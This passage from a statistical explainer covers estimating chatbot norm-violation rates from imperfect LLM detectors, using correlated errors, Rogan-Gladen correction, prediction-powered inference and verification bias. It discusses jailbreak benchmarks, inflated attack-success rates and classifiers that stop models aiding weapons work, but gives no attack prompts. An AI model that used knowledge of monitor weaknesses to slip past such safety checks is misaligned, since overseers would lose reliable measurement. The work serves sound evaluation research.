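The effect is large when violations are rare. Suppose the reference model has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99. It then flags 278 of the company's 10,000 conversations, made up of 180 of the 200 violations and 98 of the 9,800 compliant conversations. A perfect detector would match only 180 of those flags, so its sensitivity would appear to be 65%, while an exact copy of the reference model would score 100%.

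Shared errors therefore make a detector look better than it is, and unrelated errors make it look worse. Which happens may depend on the kind of detector the company is testing. In Hossain and colleagues' general benchmark, frontier judges' errors correlated at about 0.4 with those of other frontier judges but at only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models. If this holds for norms too, comparison with a frontier reference will underestimate a small guard model's accuracy and overestimate another frontier judge's.

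Shared errors of this kind could also explain why the two LLMs that relabelled the Aegis items in *Safety-Flag* agreed with each other more than with the reference labels.

If the company knows how often the reference errs, it can at least put bounds on the new test's error rates. Obradović (2023), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, calculates the range of error rates that fit the data, whatever the dependence between the two tests. In one example, half of the cases are positive, the reference has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, and a new test agrees with it 90% of the time. The reference is wrong in 10% of cases, and the new test disagrees with it in 10%. If these are the same cases, the new test is perfect, but if they don't overlap at all, it repeats every mistake of the reference and adds as many of its own. Its sensitivity and specificity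 can therefore be anything from 0.8 to 1.

If we assume that the new test repeats at least half of the reference's mistakes, the range narrows to between 0.8 and 0.9.

Obradović applied this to a common rapid test for COVID-19. The rapid test's official miss rate is 15.4%, measured against a laboratory PCR test, but the PCR test also misses some infections. If the PCR test detects 90 of every 100 infected people and gives no false positives, the rapid test finds 84.6% of those 90, or about 76 people. It may also catch some of the 10 people the PCR test missed, but the data allow for at most about four. The rapid test's true miss rate is then between 20% and 23.9%, which is higher than the official figure.

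### What the detectors have in common

Even a panel whose errors are uncorrelated in the technical sense could mislead the company. Dawid and Skene's method divides the conversations into two groups so that the detectors' verdicts are unrelated within each group, but the calculation doesn't include a definition of harm, so the two groups may not correspond to harmful and harmless conversations.

Suppose that all three detectors react to any mention of a drug dose, and that each sometimes misses one. The method will then separate conversations that mention a dose from those that don't. It may estimate a sensitivity of 95%, which will be correct for mentions of doses, but the company will read it as the sensitivity for harmful advice. More detectors of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the sensitivity for harmful advice.

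Rhodes had a similar problem before settling on COVER's intervention test. Rhodes wanted to find out which conditions in the EU's AI Act a program can check. For each condition, a model wrote a check, and Rhodes compared its verdicts with those of a reference judge, assuming that a check that agreed with the judge must be a good one.

The checks' agreement with the judge was stable across cases. When Rhodes grouped the checks by how well they matched the judge on a first set of cases, agreement on new cases rose from 30% in the lowest group to 77% in the highest. But the share of conditions that were truly checkable showed no steady trend, at 56%, 75%, 63%, 62% and 79% from the lowest group to the highest.

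Rhodes says that this share "moves nowhere", which is a little strong, since the group with the most agreement also had the largest share. But much of that group's lead comes from conditions on which the judge always gave the same verdict, so a check could match it by never changing its answer. These made up 16 of the group's 43 conditions, and all 16 were checkable. Among the other 27, the share was 67%, against 62% for all conditions on which the judge's verdict varied. The labels for "truly checkable" also came from a language model, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

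Rhodes's explanation is that the judge comes from the same population of models as the panel that sorted the conditions, and so has the same blind spots. A check that reproduces the judge's verdicts will have them too.

### Asking the same model ten times

Some repairs try to model the dependence between verdicts instead of assuming independence. The simplest case is a single detector that gives several verdicts on each item. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid and Skene's method for three or more raters that agree only moderately, and counts different prompts to one model as different raters. The company would then not need to find three detectors, but repeated verdicts from one model are far from independent.

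In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025, revised 2026) measured how independent a model's repeated verdicts are. Seven open-weight models each judged whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, ten times per answer. With three prompts and two sets of questions, this made 42 settings. On the set with equally many right and wrong answers, ten verdicts were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

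A model that assumed a judge's repeated verdicts were independent underestimated the total error rate (false acceptances plus false rejections) in all 42 settings, typically by 0.31. Its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate never contained the value from human labels. This happened because a judge that accepts a wrong answer once tends to accept it all ten times. Independent verdicts would be unanimous that often only if the judge almost never erred, which pushes the model's estimated error rates towards zero.

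Zhang and Martinez's repair is a *beta-binomial* model. It gives each item its own probability of acceptance, drawn from a beta distribution, a curve that can be bell-shaped, sloped or U-shaped. Right and wrong answers have separate curves. A single extra parameter describes how strongly verdicts on the same item resemble each other. The model needs a J above zero and at least four verdicts per item. Four verdicts are not always enough, but five are enough in nearly all cases.

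On the balanced set, the new intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the human value in 90% of settings. But they were 53 percentage points wide on average, so a typical interval might run from 10% to 63%. The model also depends on the assumed shape of the curves, because a wrong answer that the judge accepts every time looks the same as a right answer, and only that shape determines how many such cases the model allows for.

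In simulations with a true total error rate of 0.25, the model was nearly unbiased when the correlation between verdicts was 0.25 or less. It underestimated the total by about 0.10 at a correlation of 0.75, and by about 0.19 at 0.90. With the benchmark's standard prompt, six of the seven real judges had correlations between 0.71 and 0.89 on the balanced set, the range where the repair works worst.

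The size of J also matters, because when J was below 0.2, the model ranked right and wrong answers no better than chance. All seven settings in which J was zero or negative used a prompt that withheld the correct answer, and a detector of harmful advice never has a correct answer to refer to.

### Weighting judges by reliability

Another weakness of Dawid and Skene's method is that it needs many items when judges give ratings on a scale, because it estimates a separate table of errors for each judge, and a five-point scale gives each table 25 cells. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) addresses this by placing all items on one scale of quality and describing each judge by how sharply its ratings rise with quality and where its cutoffs between ratings fall. Judges whose ratings follow the common scale closely get more weight, and the weights are learned without human labels.

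Ahn tested it with five judges on summaries, chat replies and translations. The table gives the rank correlation with human ratings, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Summaries, all 1,600 | Summaries, samples of 50 | Chat replies, all 360 | Chat replies, samples of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.521 | 0.526 | 0.672 | 0.668 |
| Dawid and Skene | 0.555 | 0.529 | 0.695 | 0.678 |
| AGORA | 0.556 | 0.550 | 0.705 | 0.696 |

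The gains are real but small, and they come from handling small samples and unreliable judges better. AGORA still assumes that the judges' ratings are independent given an item's quality, and that every judge's ratings rise with that same quality. If B and C share a blind spot, they will look reliable because they agree. AGORA also ranks items instead of estimating error rates, and all three benchmarks concern text quality, where most judges may well be responding to the right thing.

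### Bounds instead of estimates

The cautious alternative is to assume nothing about how the detectors' errors are related and accept a range for the prevalence instead of a single number. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that, unless the company knows something else, this range runs from 0 to 100%, whatever the panel's verdicts and however large the panel.

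To prove this, suppose that the detectors produce the same pattern of verdicts for violations as for compliant conversations. They may still agree often, for instance because they all react to conversation length. But their verdicts then contain no information about the norm and are consistent with any prevalence of violations. Assuming that violations get at least as many flags as compliant conversations doesn't help, since both may get equally many.

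Minimum values for a detector's accuracy do help. If its sensitivity is at least *a* and its specificity at least *b*, then

(share flagged + b − 1) / b ≤ prevalence ≤ share flagged / a

The company's detector flags 6.5% of conversations. If the company knows that the detector's sensitivity is at least 0.80 and its specificity at least 0.95, the prevalence is between 0.015 / 0.95 and 0.065 / 0.80, or 1.6% and 8.1%, a range that includes the true value of 2%. If the company knows only that the specificity is at least 0.93, the lower limit drops to zero.

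Several detectors can narrow the range without assuming that their errors are independent. Suppose that all three detectors flag 1.5% of the conversations, and that the company has established that at least 90% of these flags are correct. The prevalence is then at least 1.35%. Recording which detector gave each verdict can narrow the range further, because a flag from a reliable detector is stronger evidence. In an application to toxic text with three LLMs, this roughly halved the width of the range compared with only counting votes.

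All these limits depend on figures like the 0.80, the 0.95 and the 90%. The company has to get these figures from cases whose true labels it knows, because it can't work them out from how often the detectors agree. The figures must also hold for the conversations it wants to count.

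## How can a small labelled sample correct a detector's count?

The company can get these figures from a *calibration sample*, a small set of conversations that people have labelled. Suppose it picks 1,000 of its 10,000 conversations at random and compares the human labels with the detector's verdicts. For simplicity, assume the sample has exactly the same proportions as the full set. The detector then flags 16 of 20 violations and 49 of 980 compliant conversations, so the company estimates a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. For the other 9,000 conversations, it knows only that the detector flagged 6.5% of them. The methods below all treat the human labels as true, so at best they recover the count that the labellers would have reached by labelling all 10,000 conversations.

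### Working backwards from the flag rate

The equation for the share of flagged cases had three unknowns, and the sample supplies two of them. Collecting the terms that contain the prevalence gives

share flagged = (1 − specificity) + J × prevalence

The detector would flag 5% of conversations even if none were violations, and each percentage point of prevalence adds another 0.75 points. Solving for the prevalence gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

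prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / J

For the company this is (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75 = 0.015 / 0.75, or 2%, which is the true value.

The estimate is only as good as the numbers that go into it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in all three. Apart from small adjustments, it extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, where

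standard error = (1 / J) × √( f(1 − f)/n + (1 − p)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + p² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁ )

Here *f* is the share flagged among the *n* unlabelled conversations, *p* is the corrected prevalence, and the sample contains *m*₀ compliant conversations and *m*₁ violations. The adjustments include adding one right and one wrong verdict to each kind of case, so that a sample with no misses doesn't count as proof of perfect sensitivity.

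In the example, the standard error is 1.0 percentage point, and the interval runs from about 0% to 4%. With 1,000 labels, the company can't tell whether its chatbot almost never gives harmful advice or does so in one conversation out of 25. Over 80% of the variance comes from estimating the specificity, because nearly all conversations are compliant and a small error in the estimated false alarm rate affects all of them. Running the detector on another million conversations would hardly help, since the unlabelled part contributes only about 12% of the variance.

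Weak detectors give such wide intervals because the correction divides by J. A one-point rise in prevalence moves the flag rate by only J points, so estimating prevalence from the flag rate multiplies any error in that rate by 1/J. A one-point error becomes about 1.3 points when J is 0.75 and 4 points when J is 0.25. When J is zero, the flag rate is the same at any prevalence, so it can't be used to estimate prevalence.

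This happened to a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders, described in *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026). In a batch of 100 conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects, but the agent's automated quality gate flagged nothing. The gate therefore had a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, which makes the correction 0/0. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded check, and nobody had connected it to the LLM judge that scored quality. In a corpus of 220 conversations, that judge had recorded a suspected bug in 125. The remedy was to connect the gate to the judge, which no statistical correction could replace.

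Small calibration samples cause trouble even with a reasonable detector, especially in a comparison of two systems. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 48 labelled cases for each side of a comparison, and the corrected difference could have been anywhere from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points.

Sometimes a company needs only a yes or no, such as whether violations stay below 3%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the equation to convert the permitted violation rate into a permitted flag rate. For this detector, that is 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.03, or 7.25%. The observed flag rate of 6.5% is lower, but the specificity is so uncertain that this is weak evidence that the company meets its limit.

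### Adding the average correction

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI, 2023) estimates the true rate without using the detector's sensitivity or specificity. It takes the flag rate in the unlabelled conversations and adds the detector's average correction in the labelled ones, where each miss counts as +1, each false alarm as −1 and each correct verdict as 0. The sample has 4 misses and 49 false alarms, so the average correction is −45/1,000, or −4.5 percentage points, and the estimate is 6.5% − 4.5% = 2%.

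Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. In their simulations, PPI also had less bias and narrower intervals. A refined version, PPI++, did better still.

Their result is easier to understand once both methods are written as one formula:

estimate = violation rate in the labelled sample + λ × (flag rate in the unlabelled part − flag rate in the labelled sample)

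Plain PPI sets λ to 1, and PPI++ tunes it to minimise the variance. Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the Rogan–Gladen correction sets λ to 1/J. With λ at 0, the company uses only the labels. The table gives the results for the company's 1,000 labels.

| Method | λ | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0 | 0.44 points | 1.1–2.9% |
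| Tuned PPI | 0.22 | 0.40 points | 1.2–2.8% |
| Plain PPI | 1 | 0.76 points | 0.5–3.5% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.33 | 1.00 points | 0.0–4.0% |

Two of the three corrections do worse than using the labelled sample alone. To see why, suppose the flag rate is one percentage point higher in the unlabelled conversations than in the labelled ones. Since the company chose the sample at random, most of that difference is probably chance variation in the number of false alarms. Tuned PPI therefore raises its estimate by only 0.22 points. The Rogan–Gladen correction raises it by 1.33 points, as if extra violations had caused the whole difference.

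Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan–Gladen correction beats labels alone. If a detector's sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction can do so only if J exceeds 0.71. At a J of 0.75, the prevalence must be between 26% and 74%, and at a prevalence of 2%, J must be at least about 0.96. They also tested seven LLM judges on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. None was accurate enough for the correction to beat labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. The much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark.

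The Rogan–Gladen correction is the better choice when the labelled cases have a different mix from the cases to be counted. Suppose the company's 1,000 labels come from a test set in which half of the conversations are violations. The detector misses 100 of the 500 violations and wrongly flags 25 of the other 500 conversations, so the average correction is now +7.5 points, and plain PPI gives an estimated prevalence of 14%. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 2%, because changing the mix doesn't change the detector's sensitivity or specificity. As Lee and colleagues stress, the method assumes only that the detector flags the same share of violations in both sets, and the same share of compliant cases. If the labels come from a random sample of the company's own conversations, though, tuned PPI is the better choice.

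### How many labels can a detector save?

Even tuned PPI gains little in the example. When unlabelled cases far outnumber labelled ones, the share of labels it saves, compared with using labels alone at the same precision, is roughly the squared correlation between the detector's verdicts and the human labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) proposes ranking automatic metrics by a version of this number. The company's detector agrees with the truth on 94.7% of conversations, but its squared correlation is only 0.18, so tuned PPI would still need at least 820 labels to match the precision of 1,000 labels used alone.

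*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that such small savings are normal. It proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of removing the judge's bias can cut the number of labels needed by more than half, however many unlabelled cases are available.

Suppose a detector of rare violations errs at least as often as the chatbot breaks the norm. The detector's errors are its misses plus its false alarms, and the chatbot's violations are the misses plus the catches. There must then be at least as many false alarms as catches, so at most half of the flags are correct. If the detector does better than chance, its squared correlation can't exceed its precision, so the saving is at most half. The company's detector errs in 5.3% of conversations and the chatbot breaks the norm in 2%, so this limit applies. The detector's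 precision is 25%, which lowers the limit to a quarter.

This gets worse as chatbots become safer, because when violations are rarer, fewer detectors will err less often than the chatbot they are checking. Dorner and colleagues found that the number of labels needed fell by more than half only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones. Those models are old now, but the theorem holds for newer ones too.

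Even a modest saving in labels can be worthwhile when they are expensive. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, added verdicts from Claude 3 Sonnet to 30 human annotations of search results. The standard error fell from 4.45 to 3.50, about the same as using 48 human annotations alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for the number of labels a study needs. They reduce to the ordinary formulas when the predictions carry no information.

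The theorem assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample. A company may do better by concentrating its labels where the detector is most often wrong, but the estimate then has to account for how the company chose the cases. Most work on PPI assumes a sampling scheme fixed in advance, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), although some extensions allow cases to be chosen as labelling proceeds.

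### Bounded errors and larger panels

With very few labels, the estimated error rates themselves can be absurd. If the sample contains three violations and the detector happens to miss all three, the estimated sensitivity is zero. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, limit the damage by restricting how bad the judge can be:

1. Use the labelled cases to calculate a range for the judge's sensitivity and another for its false alarm rate. Each range is a 75% credible interval, which contains the true value with a probability of 75%, given the data and a neutral starting assumption.
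2. Look for the combination of prevalence, sensitivity and false alarm rate that makes all the observed labels and verdicts most probable, considering only values within the ranges.

For the company, the ranges would be roughly 67–87% for sensitivity and 4.3–5.9% for the false alarm rate. They come from the same labels that the second step uses, so they add no new evidence and only exclude implausible answers from the search. Each range misses the true value about a quarter of the time, and the estimate is then biased. Shen and colleagues accept this bias to reduce random variation.

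The trade reduced the mean squared error modestly in the experiments, by up to about 9% relative to other methods that treat all cases alike. Adding about 10% more labels would have a similar effect. Grouping the cases by the judge's confidence, and using separate error rates for each group, reduced the error by up to about 30% relative to the best alternative. Both gains were largest when labels were scarce.

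Improving the predictions also saves labels. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) argues against keeping only the best few detectors when labels are available to learn how far to trust each one. A judge that picks the better of two responses only 30% of the time is as informative as one that picks it 70% of the time, because a company can reverse its verdicts. Disagreement from weak judges also helps identify doubtful cases.

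Li combined the judges' verdicts into a probability for each case and adjusted it using the labels. On the benchmark RewardBench 2, the full panel of 174 models had a log-loss of 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the five most accurate. Log-loss penalises confident mistakes, and a perfect score is zero.

These numbers imply that both panels typically gave the right answer a probability of about 99%, so the task was easy for them. Li's main experiments also used half of each benchmark as labelled data and covered only comparisons between two responses with a known answer. Whether weak judges help on contested norms with rare violations is an open question. If they do, the panel's probabilities could replace the single detector's verdicts in PPI, and the more closely those probabilities correlated with the labels, the fewer labels would be needed.

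### Error rates from somewhere else

Since labels are expensive, it is tempting to measure a detector's error rates once and reuse them. Suppose the company measured its specificity of 0.95 on last year's chatbot. The new chatbot talks more about medicines, which sets off more false alarms, and the specificity has dropped to 0.93. The prevalence is still 2%. The detector now flags

0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.07 = 8.46%

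of conversations, and the old error rates give (0.0846 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75, or 4.6%. An unnoticed change of two points in specificity has more than doubled the estimated violation rate. The interval doesn't warn the company, because it covers only the uncertainty from sampling. More labels from the old chatbot would make the wrong answer look more precise.

Sensitivity matters much less here. If it had dropped from 0.80 to 0.60 while specificity stayed at 0.95, the estimate would be 1.5% instead of 2%. When violations are rare, a company that can check only one borrowed error rate should check the specificity.

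Fiedler studied the effect of using one set of error rates to compare two models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, and an LLM judge marked the answers. The true marks were known, so Fiedler could check each estimate of the difference in accuracy. The table gives the results for the judge Mistral Large in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. A positive number means Gemma did better.

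| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw marks | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Tuned PPI, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, the correction with shared error rates favours the wrong model with high confidence, and its error is about twice that of the raw marks. The judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's. Estimating the error rates separately for each model removes the false confidence, but the resulting interval is more than 100 points wide. Tuned PPI gets the direction right but overstates the difference. It overstated the difference by a similar amount with a second judge, so the labelled questions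 may have been an unlucky sample.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference between the two values and its interval. If that interval excludes zero, as it did in biology, using the same error rates for both models is indefensible. Sharing them can still mislead when the interval includes zero, as it did in mathematics, where the shared correction wrongly favoured Qwen.

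The check can also miss changes in error rates. If the company's specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.93 while its sensitivity rises from 0.80 to 0.82, J stays at 0.75, but the old error rates would produce an estimate of 4.7%. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately is safer, and Fiedler's checklist also asks researchers to report both.

### A benchmark with a 37.9% false alarm rate

A jailbreak is a prompt crafted to get around an AI system's safeguards. The benchmarking organisation MLCommons tested how well eight open-weight systems resist jailbreaks, using a panel of LLM judges as the evaluator. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluator judged 16.4% of violating responses safe and flagged 37.9% of non-violating ones. The evaluator therefore has a sensitivity of 0.836, a specificity of 0.621 and a J of 0.457.

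With error rates like these, an absolute score means very little. The evaluator would flag 37.9% of a perfectly safe system's responses. If it flagged 40% of another system's responses, the corrected violation rate would be (0.40 − 0.379) / 0.457, or about 5%.

The benchmark's evaluator flagged 11.08% of responses to plain prompts and 18.65% of responses to jailbreaks. Both figures are below its published false alarm rate of 37.9%, so the correction gives impossible violation rates of −59% and −42%. The published error rates therefore cannot hold for the responses that the benchmark scored. If the evaluator does better than chance on the jailbreak responses, its false alarm rate there is at most 18.65%, less than half the published rate.

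The benchmark uses 264 prompts, but its error rates are borrowed from 859 labelled responses to 15 prompts in the same study. Perhaps the labelled set contains more borderline answers and fewer plain refusals, which are easy to recognise as safe. The benchmark may be considerably more accurate than its published error rates suggest, but nobody can tell by how much without labels on the scored responses. Also, one person labelled most of the 859 responses.

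Maple and colleagues accept that the unsafe-response rates aren't precise, but they defend the benchmark's grades. Most grades depend on a system's flag rate divided by a reference system's, and they argue that the division cancels part of the error that all systems share.

Shared error preserves the order of the systems, since a higher violation rate still produces a higher flag rate, but it distorts the ratios between them because false alarms add to both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose one system violates the standard in 20% of its responses and the reference system in 5%. The true ratio is 4, which earns the grade "Poor". With the published error rates, the evaluator would flag 47.0% and 40.2%, giving a ratio of 1.17 and a grade of "Good". Even with a false alarm rate of only 10%, the ratio would be 1.8 and the grade "Fair". The top grade, "Excellent", requires a flag rate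 of 0.1% or less, which even a perfectly safe system would miss if the evaluator wrongly flagged 1% of its responses.

Subtracting one flag rate from another cancels out false alarms only if they are equally common in both conditions. The benchmark's main result, the rise of 7.57 points from plain prompts to jailbreaks, is such a difference. But Maple and colleagues say that responses to jailbreaks are harder to judge, particularly when they are encoded or oddly formatted. If jailbreaks raised the false alarm rate by about 8 points, that alone could produce the whole rise.

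The ranking of the systems can also be wrong if the evaluator's errors differ between them. Dorner and colleagues prove this with an extreme case, in which a weak classifier's answers are used to grade several stronger classifiers that are right wherever it is right. Each further question that a stronger classifier gets right is marked wrong because it contradicts the weak classifier's answer, so the best classifier comes last. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluator's errors may vary between systems, attacks and hazards. For the next version of their benchmark, they plan a larger set of carefully checked labels and a new evaluator. The labels would be most useful if they came from a random sample of each system's own responses, with and without jailbreaks, because the benchmark could then correct each score without relying on error rates measured on other systems or under other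 conditions.

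## How can missed violations be counted once a detector is deployed?

Companies usually have people review the conversations a detector flags, because those are the ones they may have to act on. Suppose a detector flags 650 of 10,000 conversations, and reviewers read all 650 and confirm 160 violations. The detector's precision is then 160 out of 650, or about 25%. But nobody has read the other 9,350 conversations, so the company can't tell whether the detector caught 160 of 170 violations or 160 of 1,000.

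### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*. Doctors order a definitive test, such as a biopsy, mainly for patients whose screening test was positive. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an invented example with 500 patients.

| Scan result | Patients | Patients with a biopsy | Biopsies that found cancer |
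|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But doctors biopsied three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of the others, so the calculation left out most of the missed cancers.

The standard correction, which Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published in 1983, applies the cancer rate among each group's biopsied patients to the whole group. Two thirds of the biopsies after abnormal scans found cancer, which suggests 67 cases among those 100 patients. One in eight biopsies after normal scans found it, which suggests 50 cases among those 400 patients. By this estimate, the scan caught 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%. The correction also raises the scan's specificity from 58% to 91%.

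*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that precision needs no correction if the test result alone determines who gets the definitive test. The correction for sensitivity depends on the same condition. If doctors chose those 40 patients because they had other symptoms, one in eight would be too high a rate for the rest of the 400. For the same reason, the company can't estimate its misses from unflagged conversations it learned of through complaints.

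Researchers have often overlooked the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 diagnostic studies from 1976 to 1980, 26% of which had verification bias that their authors hadn't recognised.

### Reviewing a sample of unflagged conversations

To apply the correction, the company can pick 1,000 of its 9,350 unflagged conversations at random and have people read them. Suppose they find 4 violations, a rate of 0.4%. That implies about 37 misses among all 9,350, and a sensitivity of 160 / (160 + 37), or 81%. The true values are 40 misses and a sensitivity of 80%.

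A count as small as four is compatible with 10 to 95 misses, so the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from about 63% to 94%. The table shows how much the estimate depends on a few conversations.

| Violations found among the 1,000 | Estimated misses | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 9 | 94% |
| 2 | 19 | 90% |
| 4 | 37 | 81% |
| 6 | 56 | 74% |
| 8 | 75 | 68% |

Cronin and Vickers describe a study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Only 122 of the 435 participants had the definitive examination, which found no cases that the test had missed. A single missed case would have lowered the estimate to 70%.

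By the *rule of three*, if reviewers find no violations in *n* random cases, the true rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This is because the chance of finding none is (1 − rate)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when the rate is about 3/*n*. If the company found no violations in 1,000 unflagged conversations, it could conclude that there are at most 28 misses and that sensitivity is at least 85%. If it found none in 100, there could be as many as 280 misses, and sensitivity could be as low as 36%. Finding none in 100 would be weak evidence, because it would happen about 65% of the time at the true miss rate.

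If the detector also gives a score, the company can estimate the number of misses more precisely without reading more conversations, because misses often cluster just below the threshold. Suppose that 850 unflagged conversations score in that range and contain 32 of the 40 misses, while the other 8,500 contain 8. If reviewers read 500 from each group instead of 1,000 at random, the standard error of the estimated number of misses falls from 18 to 12. Reading 2,000 at random would reduce it by about the same amount.

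In this *score-stratified* sample, each miss in the upper group counts as 1.7 misses (850/500), and each miss in the lower group counts as 17. Reviewers will find almost nothing in the lower group, but without sampling it, the company would never learn about the violations that the detector doesn't recognise at all.

Reviewers' mistakes greatly distort the sensitivity estimate here, because nearly everything they read is compliant. If they wrongly label 0.5% of compliant conversations as violations, they will add about 5 false misses to the 4 real ones, and the estimated sensitivity will drop from 81% to 66%. A second reviewer can quickly check the few apparent misses, but finding violations that the first reviewer overlooked would require rereading the whole sample.

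### Counting with two detectors

*Capture–recapture* estimates the misses without a sample of unflagged conversations. Suppose the company runs a second detector and has people review its flags too. The first detector found 160 real violations, the second finds 120, and 96 of these are the same. The first detector therefore caught 96 of the second's 120, or 80%. If it catches the same share of all violations, the total is

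160 × 120 / 96 = 200

Together the two detectors found 160 + 120 − 96 = 184 violations, so both missed 16.

The calculation assumes that a violation caught by the second detector is no easier for the first to catch than any other violation. This is doubtful, since detectors tend to make the same errors. Suppose the two agree on 110 violations instead of 96, because both catch the obvious ones. The estimated total is then 160 × 120 / 110, or about 175, and the company has already found 170 of those. It would conclude that both detectors had missed about 5 violations, when they had missed 30. It would also put the first detector's sensitivity at 92%, which is too high.

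When two detectors tend to miss the same violations, capture–recapture underestimates the total and overestimates sensitivity. A second detector that works differently from the first should reduce the problem. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with weapons of mass destruction. Scores from a probe that reads Claude's internal activity and from a separate classifier were less similar than scores from two separate classifiers. Lower similarity doesn't make their errors independent, though, so the company should still check the estimate against a random sample.

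### Labelling only what another judge flagged

Verification bias also limits what research on LLM judges can show. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges on the answers that four open-weight models gave to 100 harmful requests under five attack methods. Another judge, StrongREJECT, screened the answers first, and people labelled only those it flagged. The researchers chose this design because most of the other answers were refusals or irrelevant text, and labelling them would have used up the budget.

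People labelled 6,642 flagged answers and judged 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless. The paper gives these shares as 78% and 22%, but the counts imply the reverse, so about 78% of the flagged answers were false alarms.

On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the four judges did little better than chance. Their accuracy depended on the model, the attack and the type of request. One judge correctly classified 45% of the answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave to plain harmful requests, and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Another judge's ROC AUC on Llama's answers was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, so changing the threshold would hardly have helped.

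These false alarms inflate the success rates that researchers report for attacks. Researchers often count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its attempts, so a method that makes thousands of attempts can appear to succeed through false alarms alone. In one comparison, such a method had the highest success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision.

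The paper's experiment measured how well judges tell harmful from harmless answers within a preselected set, from which StrongREJECT had removed the plain refusals. It doesn't show that judges are no better than a coin flip at assessing safety overall, which is what the title suggests. If that set makes up 5% of all answers, a judge that classifies 55% of it and 99% of the rest correctly has an overall accuracy of about 97%. The finding about false alarms is still important, because researchers report flagged answers as successful attacks.

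The study provides no information about misses because nobody labelled the answers that StrongREJECT passed. Multiplying a success rate by precision removes false alarms but doesn't add the harmful answers the judge missed, so the corrected rates may be too low.

The judges also tended to make mistakes on the same answers. Three of them judged 51–59% of answers correctly overall, but only 17–30% of those that all the other judges got wrong. Capture–recapture with such judges would seriously undercount violations.

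### When the conversations change

A detector's error rates can also change after validation because the cases change. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in the exam benchmark MMLU, but 26.05% of those in the harder benchmark GPQA. A company that had tested them only on the MMLU questions would have greatly underestimated how often they would wrongly flag questions from research chemists.

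Repeating the review of unflagged conversations every month detects changes poorly if the samples are small. Suppose the detector's sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%, so that misses double from 40 to 80. Reviewers who read 1,000 unflagged conversations a month will now find 8 or 9 violations on average instead of 4. If the company investigates whenever they find at least 9, it will have a false alarm in 3% of normal months but will notice the doubling in any one month only about half the time. Pooling several months would make the change easier to detect but delay the warning.

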